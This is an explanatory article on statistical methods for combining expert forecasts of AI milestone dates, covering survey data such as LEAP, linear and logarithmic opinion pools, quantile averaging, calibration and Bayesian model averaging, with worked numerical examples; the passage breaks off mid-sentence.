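# Linear Opinion Pools and Bayesian Model Averaging for Combining Expert Forecasts of AI Milestones

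## Expert forecasts of AI milestone dates and the need to combine them

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability rely heavily on expert judgment. Researchers, economists and experienced forecasters estimate the probability that AI will reach that level by a particular year, and their estimates imply dates that differ by decades. A government or company that wants to plan around these estimates has to combine them in some way. Statisticians call this forecast combination, and macroeconomists have long used it to forecast inflation and growth.

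Experts disagreed widely about AI timelines in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports fairly late dates from the April–May 2026 round (Wave 8) of a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive before 2100. If it does arrive, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The panel's "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

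Six months later the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published far earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Unless somebody deliberately slows development, they also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, by which they mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

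The two groups answered different questions. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor. Beating the top experts is, if anything, a harder test of skill, which makes the gap in dates more striking. But LEAP's panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, not when it will arrive, and a skeptical panel could take years to agree. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized an earlier LEAP question with a similar construction.

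Forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116.

Timing also explains some of the gap. The biggest influence on the November forecasts was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed, and the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. LEAP's panelists answered months before the November forecasts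 and might well answer differently today.

Expert forecasts would probably not all converge even if they used the same definitions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement but not all of it. People with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

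### Dates as probabilities

A milestone date is the year in which AI first meets a stated criterion, or "never" if AI never meets it. An expert distribution gives one expert's probability for each possible value of the date, and the probabilities add up to one.

The two common ways to draw such a distribution are as a density and as a cumulative distribution function, or CDF. The density shows how much probability falls on each year, such as 3% on 2034 and 4% on 2035. (If time is continuous, the density is probability per unit of time, and the area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the milestone arrives between them.) The CDF is the running total, so its value F(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t. A CDF cannot fall, and if an expert gives 10% to "never", it levels off at 90%. Economists call a forecast given as a distribution a density forecast,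 as opposed to a point forecast, which is a single number.

Many published AI dates are medians, which need careful interpretation when the event may not happen. LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. If G(t) is the probability of arrival by year t under that condition, the overall probability is F(t) = 0.8 × G(t), because there is a 20% probability that AGI comes after 2100 or not at all.

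| By the year | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, AGI by 2050 is less likely than not. The overall probability reaches 50% when 0.8 × G(t) = 0.5, or G(t) = 0.625. This 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution falls between 2050 and 2065, and linear interpolation puts it around 2057. An expert who gives AGI only a 40% chance of arriving before 2100 could still report a conditional median of 2035, even though their overall probability does not reach 50% this century.

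The calculation is only an illustration. The 80% and the three years are medians of answers to separate questions, and the expert with the median answer on whether AGI will come may not be the one with the median answer on when. Finding the panel's true overall distribution requires multiplying each expert's answers together before combining the results across experts.

### Scoring a forecast

An analyst needs a scoring rule to judge whether one expert forecasts better than another. One such rule, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else, so a higher score is better.

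In August 2026, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based distributions gave less than a 4% probability to AI speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that the factor had reached 1.7. If that estimate is right (METR's own range was broad), the distribution's log score was below ln 0.04, or about −3.2. A forecaster who had said 20% would have scored −1.6, and one who had said 50% would have scored −0.7. The difference between two scores depends on the ratio of the probabilities, so giving the outcome five times as much probability adds ln 5, or about 1.6, whether the step is from 4% to 20% or from 10% to 50%. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it.

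The log score also rewards honesty. If an expert believes that an event has probability p but reports q, her expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. LEAP's organizers use other proper rules (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). They score probabilities with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and percentiles with a penalty that depends on which side of the stated value the truth falls.

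A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. The log score rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish between cases.

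Calibration compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies, so checking it requires many resolved forecasts, and the arrival of AGI will supply at most one. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, though some nearer-term questions, such as LEAP's on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, will resolve within a few years.

### From three answers to a full curve

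Hardly anyone has a complete probability distribution in mind, and no survey asks for eighty yearly probabilities. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The others were given three horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability of reaching the milestone within each.

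Suppose a respondent gives machines a 10% chance of beating people at every task within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50, which were the median answers in the fixed-probabilities group. Counted from 2023, these answers are three points on a CDF, at 2028, 2043 and 2073. They don't include a probability for 2035, so the analyst chooses a family of curves and adjusts its parameters to fit the three points as closely as possible. The analyst can then read the probability for 2035, or any other year, off the fitted curve.

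Grace and colleagues chose the gamma distribution, which starts at the present and has a long right tail. It has two parameters, so in general it can match two points exactly but not three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and found that most of the fits were acceptable but some were very poor. The original method minimized squared gaps in probability, which treats an error of five percentage points the same at 50% as at 99%. When a gamma curve could not fit all three points, the method tended to match two and miss the third. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

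Adamczewski also tried flexible curves that pass through every point, and the combined result for the whole survey barely changed. But the choice of curve can matter more when respondents are scored individually. If the milestone had still not arrived after 150 years, the respondent's own answer would score ln 0.1, or about −2.3, on that question, while the curve fitted to her answers would score ln 0.0002, or about −8.5.

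A gamma CDF always approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent a 30% chance that the milestone will never arrive. In the 2023 survey, the organizers replaced answers such as "never" and "infinity" with 100,000,000 years, which is presumably why the mean answer for the 90% point was about 457,000 years while the median was 50. LEAP's separate question about whether AGI will come before 2100 handles this more cleanly, although it doesn't distinguish "never" from "after 2100".

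LEAP usually asks experts for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a quantity. Murphy and colleagues fit a gamma or beta curve to these percentiles; the beta suits quantities with both an upper and a lower limit. They caution that the curve is an extrapolation below the 25th percentile and above the 75th. Those two ranges contain half of each expert's probability and include the early years that worry many policymakers most.

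The form of the question matters even more than the choice of curve. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked for probabilities at fixed horizons put a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task 34 years away, while those asked for the dates matching fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The organizers assigned respondents to the two groups at random, so a real difference of opinion is unlikely to explain the gap. An expert's distribution therefore depends partly on how the question is asked, and no method of combining forecasts can remove an error that all the answers share.

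### Why combine them at all

Central banks face a similar problem when forecasting inflation and growth. They commonly publish density forecasts, partly because the outcomes they fear most, such as a deep recession, lie in the tails of the distribution, which a single expected figure doesn't describe. A bank's staff typically run several models, and the model that did best in one decade may do badly in the next. By combining the models' densities, the bank avoids basing its policy on only one of them. The European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia also survey professional forecasters, asking each for the probability that inflation or growth will fall in each of several ranges, and both publish the panel's average.

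A decision-maker who consults AI experts needs distributions for much the same reason. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data*, from the British defence laboratory Dstl, warns that experts' estimates often reach officials as single figures, so important decisions may rest on numbers that the experts themselves are very unsure of. Murphy and colleagues split the total variation in LEAP's forecasts, across all the questions on which panelists could express uncertainty, and attributed 51% to disagreement between forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty. A list of every expert's best guess would leave out the forecasters' own uncertainty.

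Expert forecasts need to be combined into a single distribution when a decision depends on them. Suppose an agency can spend $1 billion now on a safeguard that will prevent $5 billion of losses if AGI arrives by 2040 and will be useless otherwise. On average, the safeguard pays for itself if the probability of arrival by 2040 is above 20%. One expert says 5% and another says 60%. If the agency considers only the average costs and benefits and decides to buy, it has implicitly given the second expert a weight of more than 27%. A formal method of combination makes that weight explicit, so people can debate it.

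Sarma and colleagues, however, advise planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as estimates to optimize around, and they consider structured disagreement more valuable than consensus. An official who sees only the average cannot tell a panel that agrees on 30% from one that is split between 5% and 55%, and the two may call for different preparations. They also point out that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular policy would change the figure. Both points seem right. The first is a reason to publish the individual distributions alongside the combined one, and the second is a reason to ask experts what they expect under each policy. An agency that did both would still have to weigh its experts' answers against each other before spending money.

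Macroeconomics offers two main candidates for combining expert forecasts. The linear opinion pool is a weighted average of the experts' distributions, with weights that add up to one. Bayesian model averaging is also a weighted average, but each source's weight is the probability, given the data so far, that it is the true model.

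## The linear opinion pool and other ways to average distributions

If Fᵢ(t) is the CDF of expert i and wᵢ is that expert's weight, the CDF of the linear opinion pool is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(t),

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. The same formula combines densities. With equal weights, the pool is an ordinary average.

The name comes from Stone's *The Opinion Pool* (1961). Stone considered a group that must choose one action and agrees on how good each outcome would be, but not on how likely each is. He asked when acting on the pooled probabilities does at least as well as following the member whose advice was worst. Even this modest guarantee needs extra conditions, because a compromise between two opinions can lead to an action that neither person would have chosen. One of his two theorems covers only groups of two and restricts what the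 true probabilities can be.

Forecasters soon applied the pool to density forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, credit Winkler (1968) and Zarnowitz (1969) with the pioneering work, list Wallis (2005) among later examples, and describe the linear pool as the usual choice.

The linear pool is appealing partly because it behaves predictably. If every expert gives a 30% chance of arrival by 2040, the pooled probability is also 30%. If they disagree, the pooled probability of arrival by any given year lies between the lowest and highest individual probabilities, so the pooled median also lies between the earliest and latest individual medians.

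A linear pool also gives the same answer whether an analyst pools before or after merging outcomes. To find the probability that the milestone arrives in the 2030s, she can pool the experts' probabilities for each of the ten years and add the results, or add up each expert's ten probabilities and pool the totals. McConway (1981) proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that always have this property and also give zero probability to anything that every expert considers impossible. The property is useful for milestone dates, since the choice between years, decades and "before or after 2040" is usually a matter of convenience.

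### Two experts and four averages

Suppose experts A and B each believe that the milestone, if it hasn't yet arrived, has a constant chance of arriving each year. A's median is 5 years, meaning a 50% chance of arrival within that time, and B's is 30 years. These medians imply yearly chances of about 13% for A and 2.3% for B.

The probability that the milestone has not arrived after t years is 2^(−t/5) for A and 2^(−t/30) for B. The probability that it has arrived by year 10 is therefore 1 − 2^(−2), or 75%, for A and 1 − 2^(−1/3), or 21%, for B. The equally weighted linear pool gives 48%. It reaches 50% after 10.9 years, when the two experts' probabilities add up to 100%.

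An analyst could use quantile averaging, which averages the dates instead of the probabilities. She averages the dates by which A and B each give a 10% chance, then does the same for every other percentage. The averaged median is (5 + 30)/2 = 17.5 years. Because the two curves have the same shape, their average also has a constant yearly chance, and it gives only a 33% chance by year 10.

The geometric mean of odds works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. By year 10, A's odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3 and B's are 0.21/0.79, or about 0.26. Their geometric mean is √(3 × 0.26), or about 0.88, which corresponds to a probability of 47%. Repeating the calculation for every year produces a full CDF, with a median of 10.9 years. (With unequal weights, the analyst raises each expert's odds to the power of the expert's weight and multiplies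 the results.)

The logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric mean of the densities and rescales it so that the total probability is one:

f(t) = c × f₁(t)^w₁ × f₂(t)^w₂ × … × fₙ(t)^wₙ,

where c is the rescaling constant. For A and B, this again produces a constant yearly chance, of about 7.8%. The median is 8.6 years (the harmonic mean of 5 and 30), and the probability of arrival by year 10 is 55%.

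| | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 50 | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 75% | 99.9% | 5.0 |
| Expert B | 11% | 21% | 69% | 30.0 |
| Linear pool | 30% | 48% | 84% | 10.9 |
| Quantile average | 18% | 33% | 86% | 17.5 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 26% | 47% | 98% | 10.9 |
| Logarithmic pool | 33% | 55% | 98% | 8.6 |

All four rules weight the experts equally, but they produce medians ranging from 8.6 to 17.5 years. An analyst who reports "the average of the experts" without naming the rule omits a choice that can double the median.

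### Why the results differ

On a graph of the two CDFs with years on the horizontal axis, the linear pool averages the curves vertically and the quantile average averages them horizontally. B's dates are always six times as far away as A's, so they make up six-sevenths of the total when the analyst averages dates. B's forecast doesn't get this extra influence when the analyst averages probabilities, because no probability can be more than 100%.

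*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl et al., 2013) showed that the two averages always have the same mean but the quantile average has the lower variance. In the example, both means are 25.2 years. The linear pool puts more probability on very early and very late dates than the quantile average does.

Quantile averaging works poorly when an expert thinks the milestone may never arrive. Suppose one expert gives 10% to "never" and another gives 40%. The second expert's probability of arrival never reaches 70%, so there is no date to average with the first expert's 70% date. If the analyst treats the missing date as infinite, the average is infinite too, and the combined distribution gives 40% to "never" however little weight the second expert has. The equally weighted linear pool gives 25%.

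The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds nearly agree at year 10, but this is partly luck. For two equally weighted experts, they always have the same median, because both reach 50% when the two probabilities add up to 100%. They differ more further from the median. By year 50, A's odds are about 1,000 to 1 and B's are about 2 to 1, so the geometric mean of odds gives 98%, while the linear pool gives 84%. Odds have no upper limit, so an expert who is nearly certain has far more influence on an average of odds than on an average of probabilities.

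The same thing happens with small probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, considers one expert who gives an event a 1% chance and another who gives it 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%, while the ordinary average is 5.5%. The post favors the ordinary average for someone who trusts the experts but doesn't know which one to trust. If exactly one expert has the right probability, and each is equally likely to be that expert, then the probability of the event is ½ × 1% + ½ × 10% = 5.5%. Bayesian model averaging rests on the same reasoning. The argument is weaker if both experts could be wrong.

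For a yes-or-no event, the geometric mean of odds is the same as the logarithmic pool. The two rules give different probabilities by year 10, 47% and 55%, only because the analyst merges the outcomes at different stages. She gets 47% if she first reduces each expert's distribution to "by year 10" and "later" and then pools, and 55% if she pools the full densities first and then adds up the years. The linear pool gives 48% either way.

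This sensitivity can produce odd results. Suppose two experts both give a 20% chance of arrival before 2030, but one puts 75% on the 2030s and 5% on later dates, while the other does the reverse. The geometric means for the three periods are 0.20, 0.19 and 0.19, so after rescaling, the logarithmic pool gives 34% to arrival before 2030. This is higher than the 20% both experts gave because they disagree about what happens after 2030.

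*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) describes this as a tendency to concentrate probability where the experts agree. It also shows that averaging quantiles is equivalent to taking the harmonic mean of the densities at matching quantiles, which favors the smaller density even more strongly than the geometric mean does.

The effect is greatest when experts are confident and far apart. Suppose their densities are bell curves centered on 2030 and 2060, each with about two-thirds of its probability within five years of the center. Each expert gives only a 2% chance of arrival in the 2040s, and the linear pool also yields 2%. The quantile average and the logarithmic pool both produce an equally narrow bell curve centered on 2045, with a 68% chance of arrival in the 2040s. The geometric mean of odds puts that chance at 93%, a narrower distribution than either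 expert's, even though the experts disagree by thirty years.

Whether this is absurd depends on why the experts disagree. If one expects current methods to reach the milestone and the other thinks it needs a breakthrough that is decades away, the 2040s are unlikely on either theory and the linear pool represents the situation well. If both tried to estimate the same quantity and made independent errors, there is some reason to look between their answers. But a thirty-year gap between people who each claim to be accurate to within about five years is also good evidence that at least one of them is overconfident, and three of the four rules don't account for it. Cooke notes that moving the experts' distributions further apart does not widen the quantile average.

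Cooke mentions two advantages of geometric averaging that its advocates have emphasized. One is that it is "externally Bayesian". If all the experts learn the same new fact and agree on how likely that fact would be for each possible date, the analyst gets the same result whether the experts update before she pools their distributions or she updates the pooled distribution afterward. The linear pool with fixed weights doesn't have this property.

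The other is that geometric averaging preserves independence. Suppose A gives each of two milestones a 90% chance by 2035, B gives each a 10% chance, and both experts consider the milestones independent. Both methods give each milestone 50%, so independence would imply a 25% chance that both arrive. Geometric averaging gives 25%, but the linear pool gives 41%. This doesn't clearly count against the linear pool, because if the first milestone arrived, most people would take A's forecast for the second more seriously, and the 41% reflects that.

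The linear pool is also safer when one expert is badly wrong. Its density is never less than wᵢ times the density of expert i, so its log score can't fall more than ln(1/wᵢ) below that expert's score. With two equally weighted experts, the pool scores at most 0.69 below the better one. The logarithmic pool's score has no such lower bound. If the milestone arrived in year 60, B would score −5.2 and A −10.3. The linear pool would score −5.8 and the logarithmic pool −7.4. If any expert gives a year zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too, regardless of the other forecasts. This is a practical problem for surveys in which people answer 0% or 100%.

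### How much of the spread is disagreement

The linear pool is wide because each expert is uncertain and because the experts disagree with each other. Its variance (the average squared distance from its mean) is the sum of two terms, one for each cause.

Let μᵢ and σᵢ² be the mean and variance of expert i's distribution. The mean of the pool is μ = Σ wᵢμᵢ. For a date T, write T − μ as (T − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − μ) and square it. When the analyst averages over expert i's distribution, the first squared term becomes σᵢ² and the second stays at (μᵢ − μ)². The cross term disappears, because T − μᵢ averages zero. Taking the weighted average across experts gives

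pooled variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

The first sum is the experts' average variance, and the second is the variance of their means. For a constant yearly chance, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) equals the mean. A's mean is 7.2 years and B's is 43.3 years, so their variances are 52 and 1,873, with an average of 963. Both means lie 18.0 years from the pooled mean of 25.2, so the variance of the means is 325. The total variance is 1,288, and disagreement between the experts accounts for 25% of it.

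B is so uncertain that B's own variance makes up most of the total, which is why disagreement's share may seem low for experts whose medians differ by a factor of six. The share also depends on the scale. If the analyst measures time in logarithms, so that going from 5 years to 10 counts the same as going from 30 to 60, disagreement makes up 33% of the total. If anyone gives "never" a positive probability, the variance of the date isn't finite, so the calculation only works for a bounded quantity or for dates conditional on arrival.

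Murphy and colleagues found the roughly even split in LEAP's forecasts by applying an equivalent formula to a linear pool of the panelists' fitted curves. The split varied by question. Disagreement made up 59% of the variance in forecasts of the share of new-drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2027. For the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, it made up 35% of the variance for 2025 and 47% for 2030.

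The work-hours question also shows how much wider a pool can be than its members' own forecasts. The middle half of the pooled distribution for 2030 runs from 7.3% to 34.6% of work hours, while the median expert put the 25th percentile at 9% and the 75th at 28%.

For the survey of AI researchers, Adamczewski reports how much the experts disagreed as well as the pooled curve. The pooled chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048 was 20%, but the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

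### Why a pool of calibrated experts is too spread out

If every expert is well calibrated, one might expect their average to be well calibrated too. It isn't, unless they always agree.

For example, suppose a yes-or-no event happens half the time and two experts each consult a separate indicator that is right 80% of the time. Each expert says 80% or 20%, depending on the indicator, and both are perfectly calibrated. If the indicators err independently, the event happens in 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, of the cases where both experts say 80%, but the linear pool still gives 80%. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that, for yes-or-no events, any linear pool of calibrated forecasts that differ from each other is not calibrated.

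Gneiting and Ranjan extended it to full distributions, with a short proof. Once the outcome date T is known, Z = F(T) is the value of the forecaster's CDF at that date. If T falls at the forecaster's 90th percentile, Z is 0.9. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Because the pool averages the experts' CDFs, its Z is the weighted average of the experts' Zs. If an outcome falls at one expert's 90th percentile and another's 60th, it falls at the 75th percentile of their equally weighted pool. When the experts are calibrated, this average varies less than each expert's Z, unless the Zs always move together. For two equally weighted calibrated experts, the variance of the pool's Z is (1/12) × (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their Zs. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is about 0.063.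 Outcomes fall near the middle of the pooled distribution too often and in its tails too rarely, so the pool is too spread out, or overdispersed. The theorem holds for any number of experts and any positive weights.

A badly calibrated pool can still forecast better than any of its members. Gneiting and Ranjan simulated three calibrated forecasters who all knew one component of the outcome and each knew another that the others didn't. They fitted the combination rules on 500 cases and tested them on another 500. The variance of Z was 0.081 to 0.086 for the individual forecasters and 0.066 for the linear pool. But the pool had a better average log score, at −1.92 against −1.99 for the best individual.

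Gneiting and Ranjan also tested two corrections. The spread-adjusted linear pool narrows each expert's distribution around its own median before averaging; in the simulation, the best width was 78% of the original. The beta-transformed linear pool averages the experts' distributions unchanged, then passes the pooled probability through the CDF of a beta distribution, whose parameters α and β control how far the probability moves. If both are 1, it stays the same. In the simulation, both were close to 1.5, and the log score rose to −1.89. Values of exactly 1.5 would lower the pooled probability for A and B from 30% to 26% at year 5 and raise it from 84% to 90% at year 50. In the simulation, plain averaging accounted for about two-thirds of the total improvement over the best individual, and the beta transformation accounted for the rest.

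Analysts have to estimate these corrections from past forecasts, which is a serious obstacle for AI milestones. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, offer a closer parallel than most because they studied forecasts of when an event will happen, namely the first hard freeze of the season in Norway and neighboring areas. They simulated two sources that each had different information about the coming season. With 1,000 past years to learn from, the linear pool was too spread out, as the theorem predicts, and more flexible rules with three parameters corrected this.

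With only 20 past years, the linear pool was still too spread out, but the standard three-parameter rules were now overconfident. A version that allowed for the small sample was much better calibrated. When one source was also much better informed than the other, every combination did worse than the better source alone. Twenty resolved forecasts of comparable milestones would be an unusually long record for AI experts, so an analyst who fits a correction to their record may well overcorrect and make the combined forecast too narrow.

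Another way to reduce the spread is to take the median of the experts' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora and colleagues, 2013) found that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated. Under certain conditions, taking the median of probabilities (vertically) also gives the same result as taking the median of dates (horizontally). With only two experts, the median is the same as the mean, so this method changes nothing.

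### When the extra spread helps

The theorem assumes calibrated experts. If the experts' distributions are too narrow, some extra width improves the combined forecast, and Gneiting and Ranjan suggest this helps explain why linear pools have done well in practice. Similarly, *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, recommends narrowing the experts' distributions before pooling if they are calibrated or underconfident, but not if they are overconfident.

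Cooke's data suggest that overconfidence is common. He compared combination rules on 49 studies completed since 2006. In these studies, 530 experts in fields from volcanic eruptions to oil prices gave distributions for quantities whose true values the organizers knew or later learned. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis of accurate probabilities for 74% of the experts. It rejected the same hypothesis for the equally weighted linear pool in 2 of the 49 studies, and for the quantile average in 28.

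Each study had only 7 to 21 such questions, so passing the test is weak evidence of good calibration, and a pool that was moderately too wide could easily have passed. The 28 failures are more informative, because a test with so few questions can reject good calibration only when the error is large. The failures also make sense, because the quantile average's intervals are as wide as the experts' intervals on average, and so will be too narrow if theirs are. The linear pool, by contrast, widens when overconfident experts disagree.

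Because the linear pool is wider, it scored lower on Cooke's measure of informativeness, which favors concentrated distributions (0.49, against 1.03 for the quantile average). Lichtendahl and colleagues also argue that the shape of the quantile average can make it the better forecast even when the linear pool is overconfident. They compared the two rules on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation.

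No comparable set of resolved forecasts shows whether AI experts' distributions for milestone dates are too narrow. The linear pool's extra spread would be a serious fault only if these experts were much better calibrated than most of the experts in Cooke's studies. Until there is evidence that they are, an analyst has more reason to worry that the experts' distributions are too narrow than that the pool is too wide.

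## Bayesian model averaging and how its weights are updated

In a linear pool, the analyst chooses how much weight to give each expert. She can weight everyone equally, use her own judgment or look at the experts' past forecasts. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) instead weights each candidate model by the calculated probability that it is the true one.

Statisticians developed BMA for competing statistical models rather than competing experts. In their tutorial *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) argued that analysts who pick one model and proceed as if it had generated the data end up overconfident. The choice of model can reverse the conclusion. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, describes a study of capital punishment in which estimates from 20 models ranged from 21 lives saved per execution to 64 lives lost.

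### Where the weights come from

Suppose exactly one of the candidates M₁, …, Mₙ is true, but the analyst doesn't know which. By the law of total probability, her probability for a future outcome y is

p(y | data) = Σ P(Mᵢ | data) × p(y | Mᵢ, data).

In words, she multiplies the probability that each candidate is true by the probability of y if it is, then adds up the results. Bayes' theorem supplies the weights:

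P(Mᵢ | data) = P(Mᵢ) × p(data | Mᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Mⱼ) × p(data | Mⱼ).

P(Mᵢ) is the prior weight, which the analyst chooses before seeing any data. p(data | Mᵢ) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under candidate i. The denominator only makes the weights sum to one.

Most statistical models have unknown parameters, such as a growth rate, so the analyst must average over their possible values to find the marginal likelihood. Steel warns that the weights are typically quite sensitive to the analyst's prior assumptions about these values, and that more data don't remove this sensitivity. An expert's distribution for a milestone date has no unknown parameters, so its marginal likelihood is the probability that the expert gave to what has happened.

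When outcomes arrive one at a time, the probability of the whole series is the probability of the first outcome, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln p(y₁, …, y_T | Mᵢ) = Σ ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, Mᵢ).

A candidate's log marginal likelihood is the running total of its log scores, as Geweke and Amisano point out in *Prediction with Misspecified Models*. Each score is for a forecast made just before the outcome. If one forecaster gave 4% to something that then happened and another gave 20%, the second forecaster's odds of being the true model rise fivefold. Equal weights would become 0.17 and 0.83.

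Adding up an expert's scores is correct only if each forecast takes the earlier outcomes into account. If she answers ten questions on the same day, the sum treats them as independent, and a single misjudgment about the pace of AI progress could count against her ten times.

BMA is a linear pool that differs from others in what its weights mean and where they come from. A BMA weight of 0.3 means a 30% probability that the candidate is the true model. In an ordinary linear pool, the weights can express trust or equal treatment, or be the fixed weights that would have scored best in the past, which gives what Geweke and Amisano call the optimal pool.

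Before there are any data, BMA is the linear pool with the prior weights. An analyst with a new panel of AI experts and no reason to favor any of them therefore gets the same forecast from BMA as from the equally weighted linear pool, and the two methods diverge only as evidence comes in.

### What happens when no candidate is true

The derivation assumes that exactly one candidate is true. Suppose instead that an event happens 40% of the time, and one forecaster always gives it a 30% chance while another always gives it 60%. Both are wrong, but a linear pool with a weight of two-thirds on the first and one-third on the second gives exactly 40%.

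BMA doesn't arrive at these weights. Each time the event happens, the odds in favor of the 30% forecaster halve (0.3/0.6), and each time it doesn't, they rise by a factor of 1.75 (0.7/0.4). If it happens in 40 of the first 100 cases, the odds are 0.5⁴⁰ × 1.75⁶⁰, or about 350 to 1. The 30% forecaster now has 99.7% of the weight, and BMA gives the next event a 30% chance. With more data, the weight on the 60% forecaster shrinks further.

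The same thing happens whenever one candidate has a lasting advantage. If its log score is better by d per observation on average, the odds in its favor after n observations are roughly e^(nd), which grows without limit however small d is. Durham and Geweke (2014) explain in *Improving Asset Price Prediction When All Models are False* that the winner is the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler distance from the truth, the average amount by which its log score falls short of the true distribution's. An analyst wants this result if the truth is among the candidates. If it isn't, she ends up with the closest candidate and loses whatever the others could have added.

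In practice, the weights can collapse onto one model quickly. Geweke and Amisano gave three macroeconomic models equal weights at the start of 1966 and updated the weights every quarter. From the early 1970s onward, BMA gave essentially all the weight to one model. Over the full period to 2010, that model assigned the actual outcomes only about 8% more probability density per quarter than the runner-up, but this compounded over 179 quarters to odds of 1.7 million to 1 in its favor.

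They also constructed an example to show how much such a collapse can worsen forecasts. One model forecasts well most of the time but gives less than a 0.1% probability to a range of outcomes that occurs about 5% of the time. A second model is much worse overall but covers that range. After 100 observations, BMA gives the second model a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, while the optimal pool gives it 9%. The optimal pool's expected total log score is −230, against −269 for the better model alone and −225 for the true distribution.

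BMA can put nearly all the weight on one candidate even when the candidates are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a coin and two candidate probabilities of heads, 20% and 80%. If the coin is fair, both are equally wrong. But 55 heads in 100 tosses favor the 80% candidate by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, and a fair coin produces a result at least this lopsided more than a third of the time. Similarly, when Durham and Geweke applied weights of this kind to 42 models of daily stock returns, one group of models had nearly all the weight on most days, but the weight sometimes swung sharply from one group to another.

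Economists know that their models are false, so it may seem odd for them to assign each one a probability of being true. Steel acknowledges this tension but prefers to read the prior as a belief about which models would be "useful proxies" for the real process. That reading makes the prior weights easier to accept, but it doesn't change the updating formula, so BMA will still end up discarding all but one model even when several are useful proxies.

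### Updating on a milestone that hasn't arrived

A milestone date doesn't provide 179 quarters of data, but every year that passes without the milestone is some evidence about the experts. Expert i's probability of no arrival by year t is 1 − Fᵢ(t). After t empty years, the new weights are

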